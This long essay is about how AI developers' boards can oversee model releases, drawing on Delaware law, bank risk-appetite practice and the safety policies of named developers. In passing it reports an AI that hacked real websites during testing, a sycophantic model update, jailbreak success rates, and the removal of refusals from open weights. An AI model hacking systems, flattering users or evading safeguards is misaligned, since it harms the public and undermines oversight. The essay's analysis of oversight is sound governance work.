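Under the rule, more releases go to directors than warning time alone would allow, but for most of them the deadline is a launch date that the company set and can move. The company has to fix a dangerous fault in a live model at once, whereas it can hold back a new model until directors have met. Waiting for a quarterly board meeting could delay a release by up to 98 days, which is hard to justify for a routine update but much easier to justify for a release that nobody can undo.

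#### Open weights

The clearest case is an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download and run. Once people have copies, the developer can't withdraw the model, fix it or see how people use it. Anyone with a copy can also train it further to remove its refusals.

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 because it had not published the weights. If it had published them, people who had already downloaded them could have kept using the model even after Anthropic removed the download page.

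Open weights also lack many of the safeguards that a developer relies on. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model itself refused 91.5% of requests. The company adds classifiers and monitoring on its own systems to catch misuse that the model doesn't refuse. Someone running downloaded weights could leave those out, so directors would learn little about the risk of publishing a model's weights from test results for the hosted version with all its protections on.

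A board also cannot expect the US government to correct a mistake after release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework for covered models explicitly says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Other legal powers might still apply, but they would not retrieve copies already downloaded.

Many open releases add little risk, such as small models that can do no more than those already available for download. A company that publishes such models every month would waste its directors' time by asking about each one. The board can approve that class in advance, but it should make the decision itself and vote separately on any open model that goes beyond it. In an October 2022 email, Altman left one such model for further discussion at the next board meeting, which is soon enough for that kind of release.

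## Delegating release decisions to management

Under the sorting rule above, management would make most release decisions, as it already does at the large AI developers. The law allows this as long as directors oversee the executives they have put in charge. Directors' duties are governed by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, which is Delaware for Anthropic and OpenAI and Washington for Microsoft.

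### What Delaware lets a board hand over

Under Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a company is managed by its board or by others "under the direction of" the board. The quoted phrase allows directors to authorize the chief executive to release models. The chief executive can then delegate part of that authority to staff, but the directors remain responsible for supervising both.

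A few decisions, such as declaring a dividend or approving a merger, have to stay with the board. Model releases are not among them, however dangerous the model. A board that wants to vote on some releases has to make them reserved matters, in a resolution or in the company's bylaws.

Directors may not give up their own judgment about the company altogether, which is called abdication, but Delaware courts seldom find that they have. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the chief executive of DSC Communications, a telecoms company, had a contract that let him leave with a large payout if he believed in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably with his work. A shareholder called this abdication. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed because the directors could still overrule him, although doing so might cost the company millions. An AI developer's board could probably leave every release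 decision to its chief executive without breaking the law, but that could still be a bad arrangement.

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers, employees, board committees and outside experts tell them. The directors must reasonably believe the subject is within that person's competence, and the company must have chosen any expert with reasonable care. A director can rely on the head of safety testing to judge whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, but would have trouble defending a decision to rely on the head of sales for that. Good faith also becomes harder to show once directors have reason to distrust their source. By late 2023 OpenAI's directors doubted what Altman told them, so his word alone would have been a weak basis for believing a model had passed its safety review.

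### The duty to keep watch

Directors who delegate a decision still owe the company a duty of oversight, and shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf for neglecting it. The Delaware Court of Chancery described this duty in the 1996 *Caremark* case. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors for referrals. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for getting information to them. He also called a claim that directors neglected this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

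Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach the duty if they fail to put any reporting system in place, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Either way, they must have known that they were failing in their duties, so carelessness is not enough. AmSouth, the bank in that case, had paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. Its directors still won because the bank had compliance staff who reported to the board, even though the staff had missed the problem.

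*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders can sometimes get further. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company had safety manuals and government inspectors visited its plants, but the shareholders alleged that almost none of this information reached the directors. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring management to report on it. Executives had received positive listeria tests over several years, but the board minutes showed no sign that directors had heard about them. The Delaware Supreme Court treated food safety as "mission critical" for a company that only makes food, and let the case go ahead. The case settled for $60 million.

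The Court of Chancery found similar gaps at Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Boeing's audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks, and no committee was responsible for airplane safety. Management decided when to tell the board about safety, and often discussed it in terms of production schedules and cost. The directors didn't hold a call about the first crash until more than three weeks later, and the call was optional. The court let the shareholders pursue claims that the board had no proper reporting system and that it had ignored the first crash as a warning. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

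Neither case went to trial, and both courts had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. Most oversight claims end sooner. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed one against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had used its product to get into thousands of networks, and the full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. But the shareholders could not show that SolarWinds had broken the law or that its directors had acted in bad faith, and poor oversight of a business risk was not enough.

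Directors of large AI developers now have less reason to be reassured by SolarWinds, because California's SB 53 requires these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company broke its own framework and the board had no regular way of finding out, the case would look much more like Blue Bell's. A board can still satisfy Delaware law with a good safety presentation every quarter, even if it learns about most launches afterwards. The law therefore requires little, and boards have to design most of the arrangement for delegating release decisions themselves.

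Executives who accept the authority to release models also take on a duty of oversight. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must oversee their own areas and report serious warnings to the board.

### Who decides at each developer

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, staff assess the danger of the company's models in a Risk Report and collect internal criticism of it. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the plans that depend on it. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Because Risk Reports come out only every three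 to six months, the officer also approves individual training and release decisions.

Directors therefore learn of the decision after the two executives have made it, but they also receive the staff's objections. Blue Bell's directors allegedly received favorable reports but not the bad test results, which stayed with management.

The board keeps control of the policy. Amodei and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, at intervals of 27 to 43 days. If the board approved each one, as the policy requires, it acted more often than once a quarter. The board also receives quarterly updates on staff complaints that the company has broken the policy, and prompt notice of any confirmed complaint that involves a material safety risk.

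Some of the executives the board supervises also sit on it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, lists Amodei as a director and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as chair. The Trust elects a majority of the board, four of seven directors according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Kevin Frazier, a law professor Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen nothing in the filing that required executives to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The Responsible Scaling Policy is clearer on this point and does not ordinarily require them to defer.

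On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its latest model by six weeks and limiting employees' use of it. He said the company might extend the delay in January. The company needed better protection against misuse and against unauthorized actions by the model, such as hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) mentions no vote by the board or the Trust. A chief executive ought to be able to stop a release without waiting for either. The decision will be harder in January, when Amodei may want to release the model.

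OpenAI still follows the broad pattern it announced in 2023. As Stokel-Walker describes, its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides. A committee of directors can halt a release. This arrangement was in place when OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating. By then the company was rewriting the framework that contains these rules, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

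The other developers publish less about who decides on releases. The table uses the February 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, and the August 2025 version of xAI's Risk Management Framework.

| Developer | Who assesses or advises | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts and internal critics | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
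| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Google DeepMind | Safety staff | An internal governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team |
| Microsoft | Staff who test the model and recommend whether to deploy it | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
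| xAI | A "risk owner" for each area of risk | Unclear |

None of the six companies normally requires a vote of the full board before a release. Anthropic's arrangement is the easiest to check afterwards, because its policy identifies two posts and the documents that directors should receive. At Meta, "a leadership team" could mean almost anyone senior, so an outsider could not tell whether the right people had approved a model.

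### Anthropic's exception for risks that rivals also pose

Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't decide alone if they conclude that AI systems like Anthropic's pose a high risk, but want to go ahead because competitors' models would pose much the same risk anyway. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis. If it plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

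Directors have good reason to want a vote when management justifies a release by pointing to competitors. Every developer can make this argument about the others, so it could justify releasing a model that the company itself considers dangerous. The argument's strength also depends partly on what competitors are likely to do, which directors may understand better than they understand test results.

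But the executives largely control whether the question reaches the board. The officer interprets the policy, including what counts as a major role. If the argument only partly justifies going ahead, Anthropic has to explain it in the Risk Report but doesn't need the board's approval. Executives who want to avoid a vote also have a reason to rate the overall risk as low. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe a similar problem with the old policy, under which reaching a capability threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. By Anthropic's account, this gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

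Williams and Freund, who write for the AI policy institute GovAI, suggest that the board should also have to approve the deployment of any model above a set capability level. They expect this to be a relatively small burden. The current policy doesn't require board approval even for models that cross its automated research threshold, which concerns AI greatly speeding up AI progress. It requires an outside review of these models if the company publishes its Risk Report with important parts removed. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

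A capability trigger would give executives less room to choose how they justify a release, but somebody still has to judge whether a model has reached it, which can be difficult. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator with access to private data, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A board that adopts a capability trigger should therefore let either management or an outside reviewer declare that a model has reached it.

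### The parts of a delegation

A board can delegate release decisions to management in a resolution of about a page. The sample terms below would suit a developer whose board meets quarterly.

| Part | Sample term |
|---|---|
| Named people | The chief executive and the head of safety, acting together, each with a named deputy |
| Scope | Updates, system prompts, safeguards and access for models on the company's own servers, including internal use |
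| Limits | The approval criteria attached to the resolution |
| Expiry | The end of the second scheduled board meeting from now, or earlier if a model reaches a new capability level |
| Duty to report | A message to every director before each release, including any objection from safety staff |
| Revocation | The board by majority vote, with one named director able to suspend the delegation until the board meets |

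A board that delegates to "management" may find after an accident that each of two executives thought the other had approved the release. Delegating to a post without naming the person can also cause trouble. Three people served as OpenAI's chief executive within five days in November 2023, so a delegation to "the chief executive" would have passed to each of them in turn. Deputies matter because somebody has to be available when a model goes wrong at three in the morning, as Grok did. Anthropic's policy provides no deputy for the Responsible Scaling Officer and no rule for disagreements between the officer and Amodei. The safest rule is to hold the release until both agree.

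The people named also need staff who can test the models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A board should ask to be told about any such reorganization, since it may have delegated release decisions on the assumption that a particular team would check the results.

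If the delegation's scope is too narrow, a dangerous release can go ahead without anyone applying the rules. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks and has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, although hacking was one of Amodei's reasons for the delay in November. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the main categories. It also notes that the August report described a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic intended only for internal use. A delegation covering only public launches would not have applied to that model.

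If the board sets no limits, an executive can meet every other term of the delegation and still release a model that the directors would have refused. Cost makes this more likely. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra has a computing overhead of about 20%. The company could therefore save a lot of money by loosening it, and an executive with unlimited authority could do so without asking anyone, perhaps in response to a rival's price cut.

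A delegation with no expiry date can stay in force after the facts it was based on have changed. If OpenAI's directors had authorized executives in early 2026 to release models, they would have been thinking of models below the Critical level, which Astra reached that summer. An expiry date makes the board reconsider the delegation even if no director raises it. The delegation should expire at the second scheduled meeting rather than the next one, so that if a crowded agenda delays renewal, someone at the company can still approve updates. The authority to withdraw or repair a model should never expire.

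Blue Bell and Boeing had no board-level duty to report. However it is worded, such a duty is limited because management can only report what it knows. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic ran a safety test in which its AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and the AI hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic didn't notice until it reviewed its old records after the events at OpenAI. Until then, its executives could have followed a strict reporting rule without telling the directors about the incidents. The board should therefore also require management to check its records regularly and to report how much it checked as well as what it found.

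The power to revoke a delegation needs the most care, because if only the full board holds it, nobody can use it between meetings unless somebody calls a special one. Delaware law allows single-member committees, so the board can authorize one director to suspend a delegation until the full board meets. Suspension also gives directors a milder option than dismissing the chief executive, which at OpenAI led to a revolt by employees and pressure from investors.

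Directors will also hesitate to revoke an executive's authority if that executive can have them replaced. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, the directors could probably still revoke Amodei's authority over releases at any time, but the employees' votes might decide a dispute that lasted for months.

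## Writing approval criteria in advance

When a board delegates release decisions, management must be able to apply the board's limits without consulting a director. Bank boards faced this problem long before AI developers did. A large bank makes loans and trades all day, and its directors see almost none of them beforehand, though enough bad ones could ruin it. Bank supervisors therefore expect the board to decide in advance how much risk the bank may take and to set this out in a written risk appetite statement. An AI developer's board can likewise set standing approval criteria, the conditions under which management may release a model without asking the board again.

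### What banks write down

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, began a program of "heightened expectations" for large banks in 2010. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, then published common definitions in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The OCC cited these principles when it turned its program into formal guidelines for banks with at least $50 billion in assets (OCC, 2014). A later proposal would raise that threshold to $700 billion (OCC, 2025).

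The Financial Stability Board defines risk appetite as the total amount and types of risk an institution is willing to take to carry out its business plan. This has to be less than its risk capacity, the most it could take before breaking its legal and financial constraints. Limits then divide the appetite into numbers for each business line or type of risk. An AI developer could use the same parts:

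| Part | At a bank | For model updates |
|---|---|---|
| Appetite | How much loss the bank will risk, and of what kind | How much misuse the company will tolerate |
| Limit | The most that one business line may lend or lose | The worst acceptable result on a named test |
| Early-warning level | A point below the limit where managers start to reduce risk | A result below the limit that staff must explain to directors |
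| Escalation trigger | A breach serious enough to go to the board | A result over the limit, or no result at all |

Both sets of standards include the idea of an early-warning level, though neither uses the term. The Financial Stability Board wants executives to act on exposures that are close to a limit. Under the guidelines in OCC (2023), a bank should set limits that prompt it to reduce risk before its capital or earnings are in danger.

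Under the OCC guidelines, the board or its risk committee approves the bank's risk appetite statement at least once a year and receives reports on it at least quarterly. The bank also decides in advance which breaches go to the board and how quickly. It must then explain in writing how it resolved each breach, and repeated breaches should have consequences for the people responsible. The limits stay in force between meetings, and management tells directors sooner if something goes wrong.

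Some boards only "receive" or "note" a statement that management has already approved. The Financial Stability Board observes that directors who approve the statement tend to understand it better, and tells supervisors to check the minutes for signs that the board approved it without scrutiny. At an AI developer, directors should at least ask why management proposed each limit and which recent releases would have failed it.

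The board can turn the statement into a standing approval by adding one sentence to the delegation, allowing management to release any update that meets every criterion and requiring it to take all others to directors. A missing result has to count as a failure. Otherwise staff could skip a test and truthfully report that nothing had exceeded the limit.

The comparison with banks is limited because a bank can state most of its risks in money, add them up, and draw on long records of loan defaults. An AI developer has no common unit for a stolen password and a biological weapon, and a test score is not a probability of harm. The Financial Stability Board recognizes that some risks, such as damage to a bank's reputation, are hard to quantify, and it accepts written statements for these if they include a boundary or indicator that the bank can monitor. An AI developer's board will need more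 of these statements than a bank's does.

### What safety frameworks contain

Developers use a similar idea in their safety frameworks. They typically name a capability threshold, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and specify which safeguards a model needs once it crosses that threshold. Using this rule as a release criterion requires measuring both whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards work.

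Few frameworks set numerical thresholds for either capabilities or safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, often because they relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". None scored above 10% for numerical safeguard thresholds. The paper's example of such a threshold is a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help.

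Some developers have said how much harm they would count as severe. OpenAI's figure is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But Stelling and colleagues found no developer that paired a severity threshold with an acceptable probability. A director couldn't tell from either figure whether the company would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster each year.

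OpenAI has a numerical threshold for AI that improves itself. It is met when an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. The threshold is unusually precise, but staff would need months of data to apply it, so they can't use it to decide whether to release an update within days.

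The missing numbers may reflect a lack of reliable methods. A developer that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analyzing and evaluating risk, the category that includes thresholds. Companies may also have unpublished internal limits, which a director can ask to see. Stelling and colleagues would not have counted these because they scored only the frameworks.

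Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Any board that wants to approve tests in advance will face the same problem.

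Version 3, in February 2026, did the same for safeguards. Earlier versions had listed the controls that more capable models would need, which Anthropic came to regard as "overly rigid". Under the new version, the developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. If a model could help someone with a science degree make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that using the product or stealing the weights won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic admits that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

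Anthropic recommends the strong argument for the whole industry, but doesn't promise to provide one itself if competitors don't. It does promise one in some cases, such as when it clearly has the lead in highly capable models. For models that could help with such weapons, it commits to keeping its existing protections or better ones. In most circumstances, then, Anthropic's executives could release a model without a strong argument and still comply with the policy.

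Each kind of criterion has a different weakness when executives apply it without directors present:

| Criterion | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on a named test | Two people with the same result will reach the same answer | The test may miss the real danger |
| A list of required safeguards | Staff can confirm that each one is running | A safeguard can be running and still not work |
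| A strong argument | It can cover dangers that nobody foresaw | The executives who want to release the model decide whether the argument is strong |

Numerical criteria suit weekly updates, because nobody can write and properly criticize a new safety argument every week. A written argument works better for a new model, because the company can delay the release while directors read the argument. A board can combine the two by accepting an argument for one version of a model and then limiting how far updates may depart from that version. For the company's more dangerous models, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy similarly required staff to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was still within the accepted range of risk.

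### A one-page statement, worked through

Suppose a developer updates its chatbot every week, and the board has just reviewed and approved the current version. To test for misuse, staff make 20,000 scripted attempts to get forbidden help from the chatbot. They succeed 400 times, so the misuse success rate is 2.0%. The board's first draft of its approval criteria has a single rule, which allows management to release an update if this rate is no more than 0.5 percentage points higher than for the version being replaced.

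Each update becomes the baseline for the next, so after n updates the rule allows a rate of up to 2.0 + 0.5n percent. With 13 weekly updates in a quarterly board cycle, the rate could rise from 2% to 8.5%. Out of every 10,000 such attempts, 850 would then succeed instead of 200. Management would have followed the rule every week, and no weekly report would have shown a rise of more than half a point.

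In practice, some updates would lower the rate, partly offsetting those that raise it. But the rate could keep rising if every update responded to the same pressure, such as customers complaining that the chatbot refuses harmless requests. The OCC, which supervises banks, addresses a version of this problem by requiring that the limits for a bank's separate units, added together, stay within the limit for the whole bank. A developer similarly has to check that the changes allowed in successive updates, added together, stay within an overall limit.

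It can do this with a cumulative cap, measured against the last version that directors reviewed. If the cap is 1.0 point, two updates at the full allowance use it up and the third has to go to directors. Here is how four more ordinary updates would fare:

| Update | Misuse rate | Change from previous version | Change from reviewed version | First draft | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | +0.4 | +0.4 | Release | Release |
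| 2 | 2.3% | −0.1 | +0.3 | Release | Release |
| 3 | 2.8% | +0.5 | +0.8 | Release | Release and warn directors |
| 4 | 3.2% | +0.4 | +1.2 | Release | Hold for directors |

Directors can gradually loosen the standard too. If they accepted another percentage point at each of four quarterly reviews, the rate would rise from 2% to 6% in a year. The statement therefore also needs an absolute limit, say 4%, that applies whatever the latest baseline is.

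#### How many attempts to make

With too few attempts, whether an update passed would depend mostly on chance. If staff made 1,000 attempts on each version instead of 20,000, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of about 0.63 points. An update that changed nothing would appear to break the 0.5-point limit about one time in five, and an update that added a full point would pass about a quarter of the time. If staff could repeat the comparison three times and keep the best result, the full-point update would pass more than half the time.

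With 20,000 attempts, the standard error falls to about 0.14 points and both mistakes become rare. This assumes the attempts are independent, so the company would learn much less from thousands of slight variations on one trick. The statement should fix the number and variety of attempts and require staff to count every run.

#### When the test stops working

A test stops being useful when safe and unsafe models get about the same score. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a related problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it wanted. With a misuse test, the more likely problem is that developers train the chatbot to refuse the scripted tricks. The success rate of those tricks then falls toward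 zero, while newer ones still work.

Staff can check for this every month in two ways. They can run the test on a copy of the model with its safeguards switched off. That copy should do badly, and if it does almost as well as the live product, the test isn't measuring the safeguards. They can also ask people who haven't seen the script to invent new attacks. If the new attacks succeed much more often than the scripted ones, the script is out of date.

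If the test fails either check, the standing approval stops until staff have a replacement test. They must then run the replacement on both the version directors last reviewed and the new update, since a 2% rate may mean very different things on the two tests. The company therefore has to keep a working copy of the reviewed version.

The finished statement still fits on a page:

| Part | Term |
|---|---|
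| Appetite | The company will not accept a lasting rise in misuse to make a product cheaper or more popular |
| Measure | The share of 20,000 varied attempts that get forbidden help from the complete product |
| Limit per update | 0.5 points above the version it replaces |
| Cumulative cap | 1.0 point above the last version directors reviewed |
| Absolute limit | 4.0%, which only the full board can raise |
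| Early-warning level | 0.7 points above the reviewed version |
| Escalation trigger | A result over any limit, a missing result or a failed monthly check |
| Exception | Management may always ship an update that lowers the misuse rate, and tells directors if the result is still over a limit |
| Expiry | The second scheduled board meeting from now, or earlier if the model reaches a new capability level |

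Without the exception, the statement could block a repair. If new attacks showed that the live version's real rate was 6%, an update that reduced it to 4.5% would make customers and the public safer but would still exceed the absolute limit.

A real statement would need limits for several other risks, since OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update might have passed a misuse test easily. But it can't cover every risk. The Financial Stability Board advises institutions to weigh the completeness of their limits against the cost of monitoring them, and a developer with 200 limits would probably breach some every week and people would stop paying attention.

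### How good criteria go wrong

Vague wording is the easiest fault to find in advance. If an approval rule forbids a "significant" rise in misuse, the executive who wants to ship the update decides what is significant. Directors can test a draft by giving two teams the same results and asking each whether the update may ship. If the teams disagree, the wording is still too vague.

Companies have a reason to keep their published frameworks vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a loose one. A board's internal statement can be more exact because it doesn't have to be public.

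A company may also loosen a clear limit when a model is about to fail it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's cyberattack thresholds, and the final framework in August left them out. Google DeepMind also made a threshold less precise in 2025. Its framework had given doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration, but the next version compared progress only with "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, though the timing doesn't prove that either company was avoiding its own rules.

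Anthropic's explanation for a similar change is more convincing. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It said the extra days had produced better tests and the short interval had led staff to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. This may well be true, although a company that only wanted to run fewer tests could give the same explanation.

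Directors can't always tell whether a reason for relaxing a limit is sound or just convenient, but they can control when the change takes effect. If the board relaxes a limit after a model fails it, the new limit should apply only to later models. The company could still ask directors to approve the failed model's release as an override, which would be recorded as an exception. Boards should also be wary of limits that depend on what competitors do. The Financial Stability Board says banks shouldn't base limits strictly on comparisons with their peers, because a whole industry can take on too much risk together.

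Even a clear and stable limit is useless if staff test one checkpoint and ship another. This can happen without bad intent, because tests take several days and an engineer may fix a fault or train the model a little further in the meantime. Even a narrow change can have unintended effects. OpenAI meant its June 2025 replacement for o4-mini only to improve the length of answers, but had to withdraw it when content flags increased.

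Broad safety assessments can't fill this gap. Anthropic's Risk Reports may describe its models as they stood 30 days before publication, so a report on a model updated weekly could be four versions out of date. That delay is reasonable for a long report on overall risk, but such a report can't show that this week's update is safe to release.

The company can use software to largely prevent the release of versions that haven't passed testing. Before testing, staff record a digital fingerprint of the weights, system prompt, filters and settings. The release system blocks any combination without a passing result for the same fingerprint. If xAI had applied such a check to the complete instructions that Grok received, it could have stopped the July 2025 code update that brought back old instructions. The fingerprints also let later reviewers confirm what the company tested.

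### Criteria that age between meetings

Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force in 134 days, so several sets of approval criteria would have gone out of date before a quarterly board met again.

| Version | In force from (2026) | Days since previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2 | 37 | Clearer definition of the automated research threshold |
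| 3.2 | April 29 | 27 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26 | 27 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8 | 43 | Another revision of the automated research threshold, and new rules for Risk Reports |

Many of the edits were minor, such as corrections to style and terminology, but two thresholds changed in ways that could affect a release. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the automated research threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress, which is probably harder to double, because doubling research work doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic called this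 a minor clarification on its public update page, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog.

In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other causes slowed it down enough to keep overall progress level. This made the threshold harder to reach on at least one reading. Anthropic also conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

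Under version 3.0, a model crossed the weapons threshold if it gave significant help toward weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The newer definition lowers the required harm to about that of COVID-19, but requires the model to be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists. A model that gave a team useful help without replacing such an expert might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

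If, in February, a board had approved the release of any model "below the automated research threshold", that approval would have meant something different by July. A standing approval should therefore cite a numbered version of the policy, and that version should govern releases until directors adopt a newer one. Anthropic's board already has to approve changes to the policy, so it could update the standing approval in the same vote.

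A board that meets a few times a year can let management tighten criteria immediately but require directors' approval to loosen them. A change that does both should count as loosening, or executives could avoid a vote on a much weaker limit by adding a small safeguard. Under this rule, Anthropic's management could have adopted version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy at once, because it only added oversight. Version 3.3 would have needed a vote because of its change to the weapons threshold. So would version 3.4, which stopped guaranteeing all regular staff access to completely unredacted Risk Reports and promised it to at least 200 employees instead. Version 3.1 would also have needed a vote, even though Anthropic called it minor, because it clarified an ambiguous threshold by choosing the interpretation that was harder to reach.

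## Running a safety committee between board meetings

A safety committee can handle releases that come too fast for the full board but are too serious to leave to executives. Because it has only a few members, it can meet sooner, and the board can choose directors who understand the tests.

A safety committee has only the powers the board gives it, through the committee's charter or a board resolution. Section 141(c) of Delaware's General Corporation Law allows a board to give a committee of directors nearly all of its own powers. The main exceptions are changing the bylaws and approving matters, such as mergers, that shareholders must vote on. A committee of three directors could therefore block a model, and its decision would bind the company as much as a full board vote. But if the charter or resolution only gives the committee the job of "overseeing" safety, it may have no right to block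 a model.

A standing committee, such as an audit committee, continues from year to year and builds knowledge of its subject. Boards form special committees for a single matter, often because some directors have a conflict of interest, and dissolve them afterwards. A special committee would suit an investigation into whether a chief executive misled the board about a safety review, but it would be a poor way to oversee weekly releases.

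An advisory panel can include anyone, and the company is free to ignore it. OpenAI, for example, has planned a council of outside experts to advise it on where useful capabilities end and potential misuse begins, starting with cybersecurity. A panel's name can be misleading. The "Frontier AI Governance Board" at G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, consists of the company's general counsel and three other managers.

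### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, shortly after the company began training its next major model. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two senior figures in its safety work, had left that month. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products", and Fortune (2024) noted that this could draw scrutiny to Altman's place on the new committee.

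The other directors on the committee were Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five of OpenAI's technical and policy leaders, including the heads of preparedness and security, were also members (OpenAI, 2024). The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman therefore helped oversee his own decisions, alongside staff who worked for him.

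On September 16, 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair, and Altman left. The remaining members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) promised them briefings on the safety tests for major releases, reports on how models behaved after release, and regular contact with safety staff. The committee would also approve the company's criteria for launching models.

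OpenAI's announcement gave the safety committee authority to delay a release "along with the full board", but did not make clear whether the committee could act alone. The committee had already reviewed the test results for OpenAI's o1 model, but OpenAI did not say whether the review ended before the launch.

#### The California memorandum

In October 2025, OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it and holds a 26% stake. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the change in return for commitments OpenAI made in a memorandum of understanding. Stokel-Walker reports that, under the memorandum, the safety committee can require changes to safety procedures and can even halt a release that meets the company's own thresholds.

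This matters because thresholds can be wrong or incomplete. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update passed every test that could have blocked its release, so a committee limited to enforcing the company's criteria would have had no grounds to stop it. Under the memorandum, directors could have held the update because expert testers were uneasy, if the directors had known about it.

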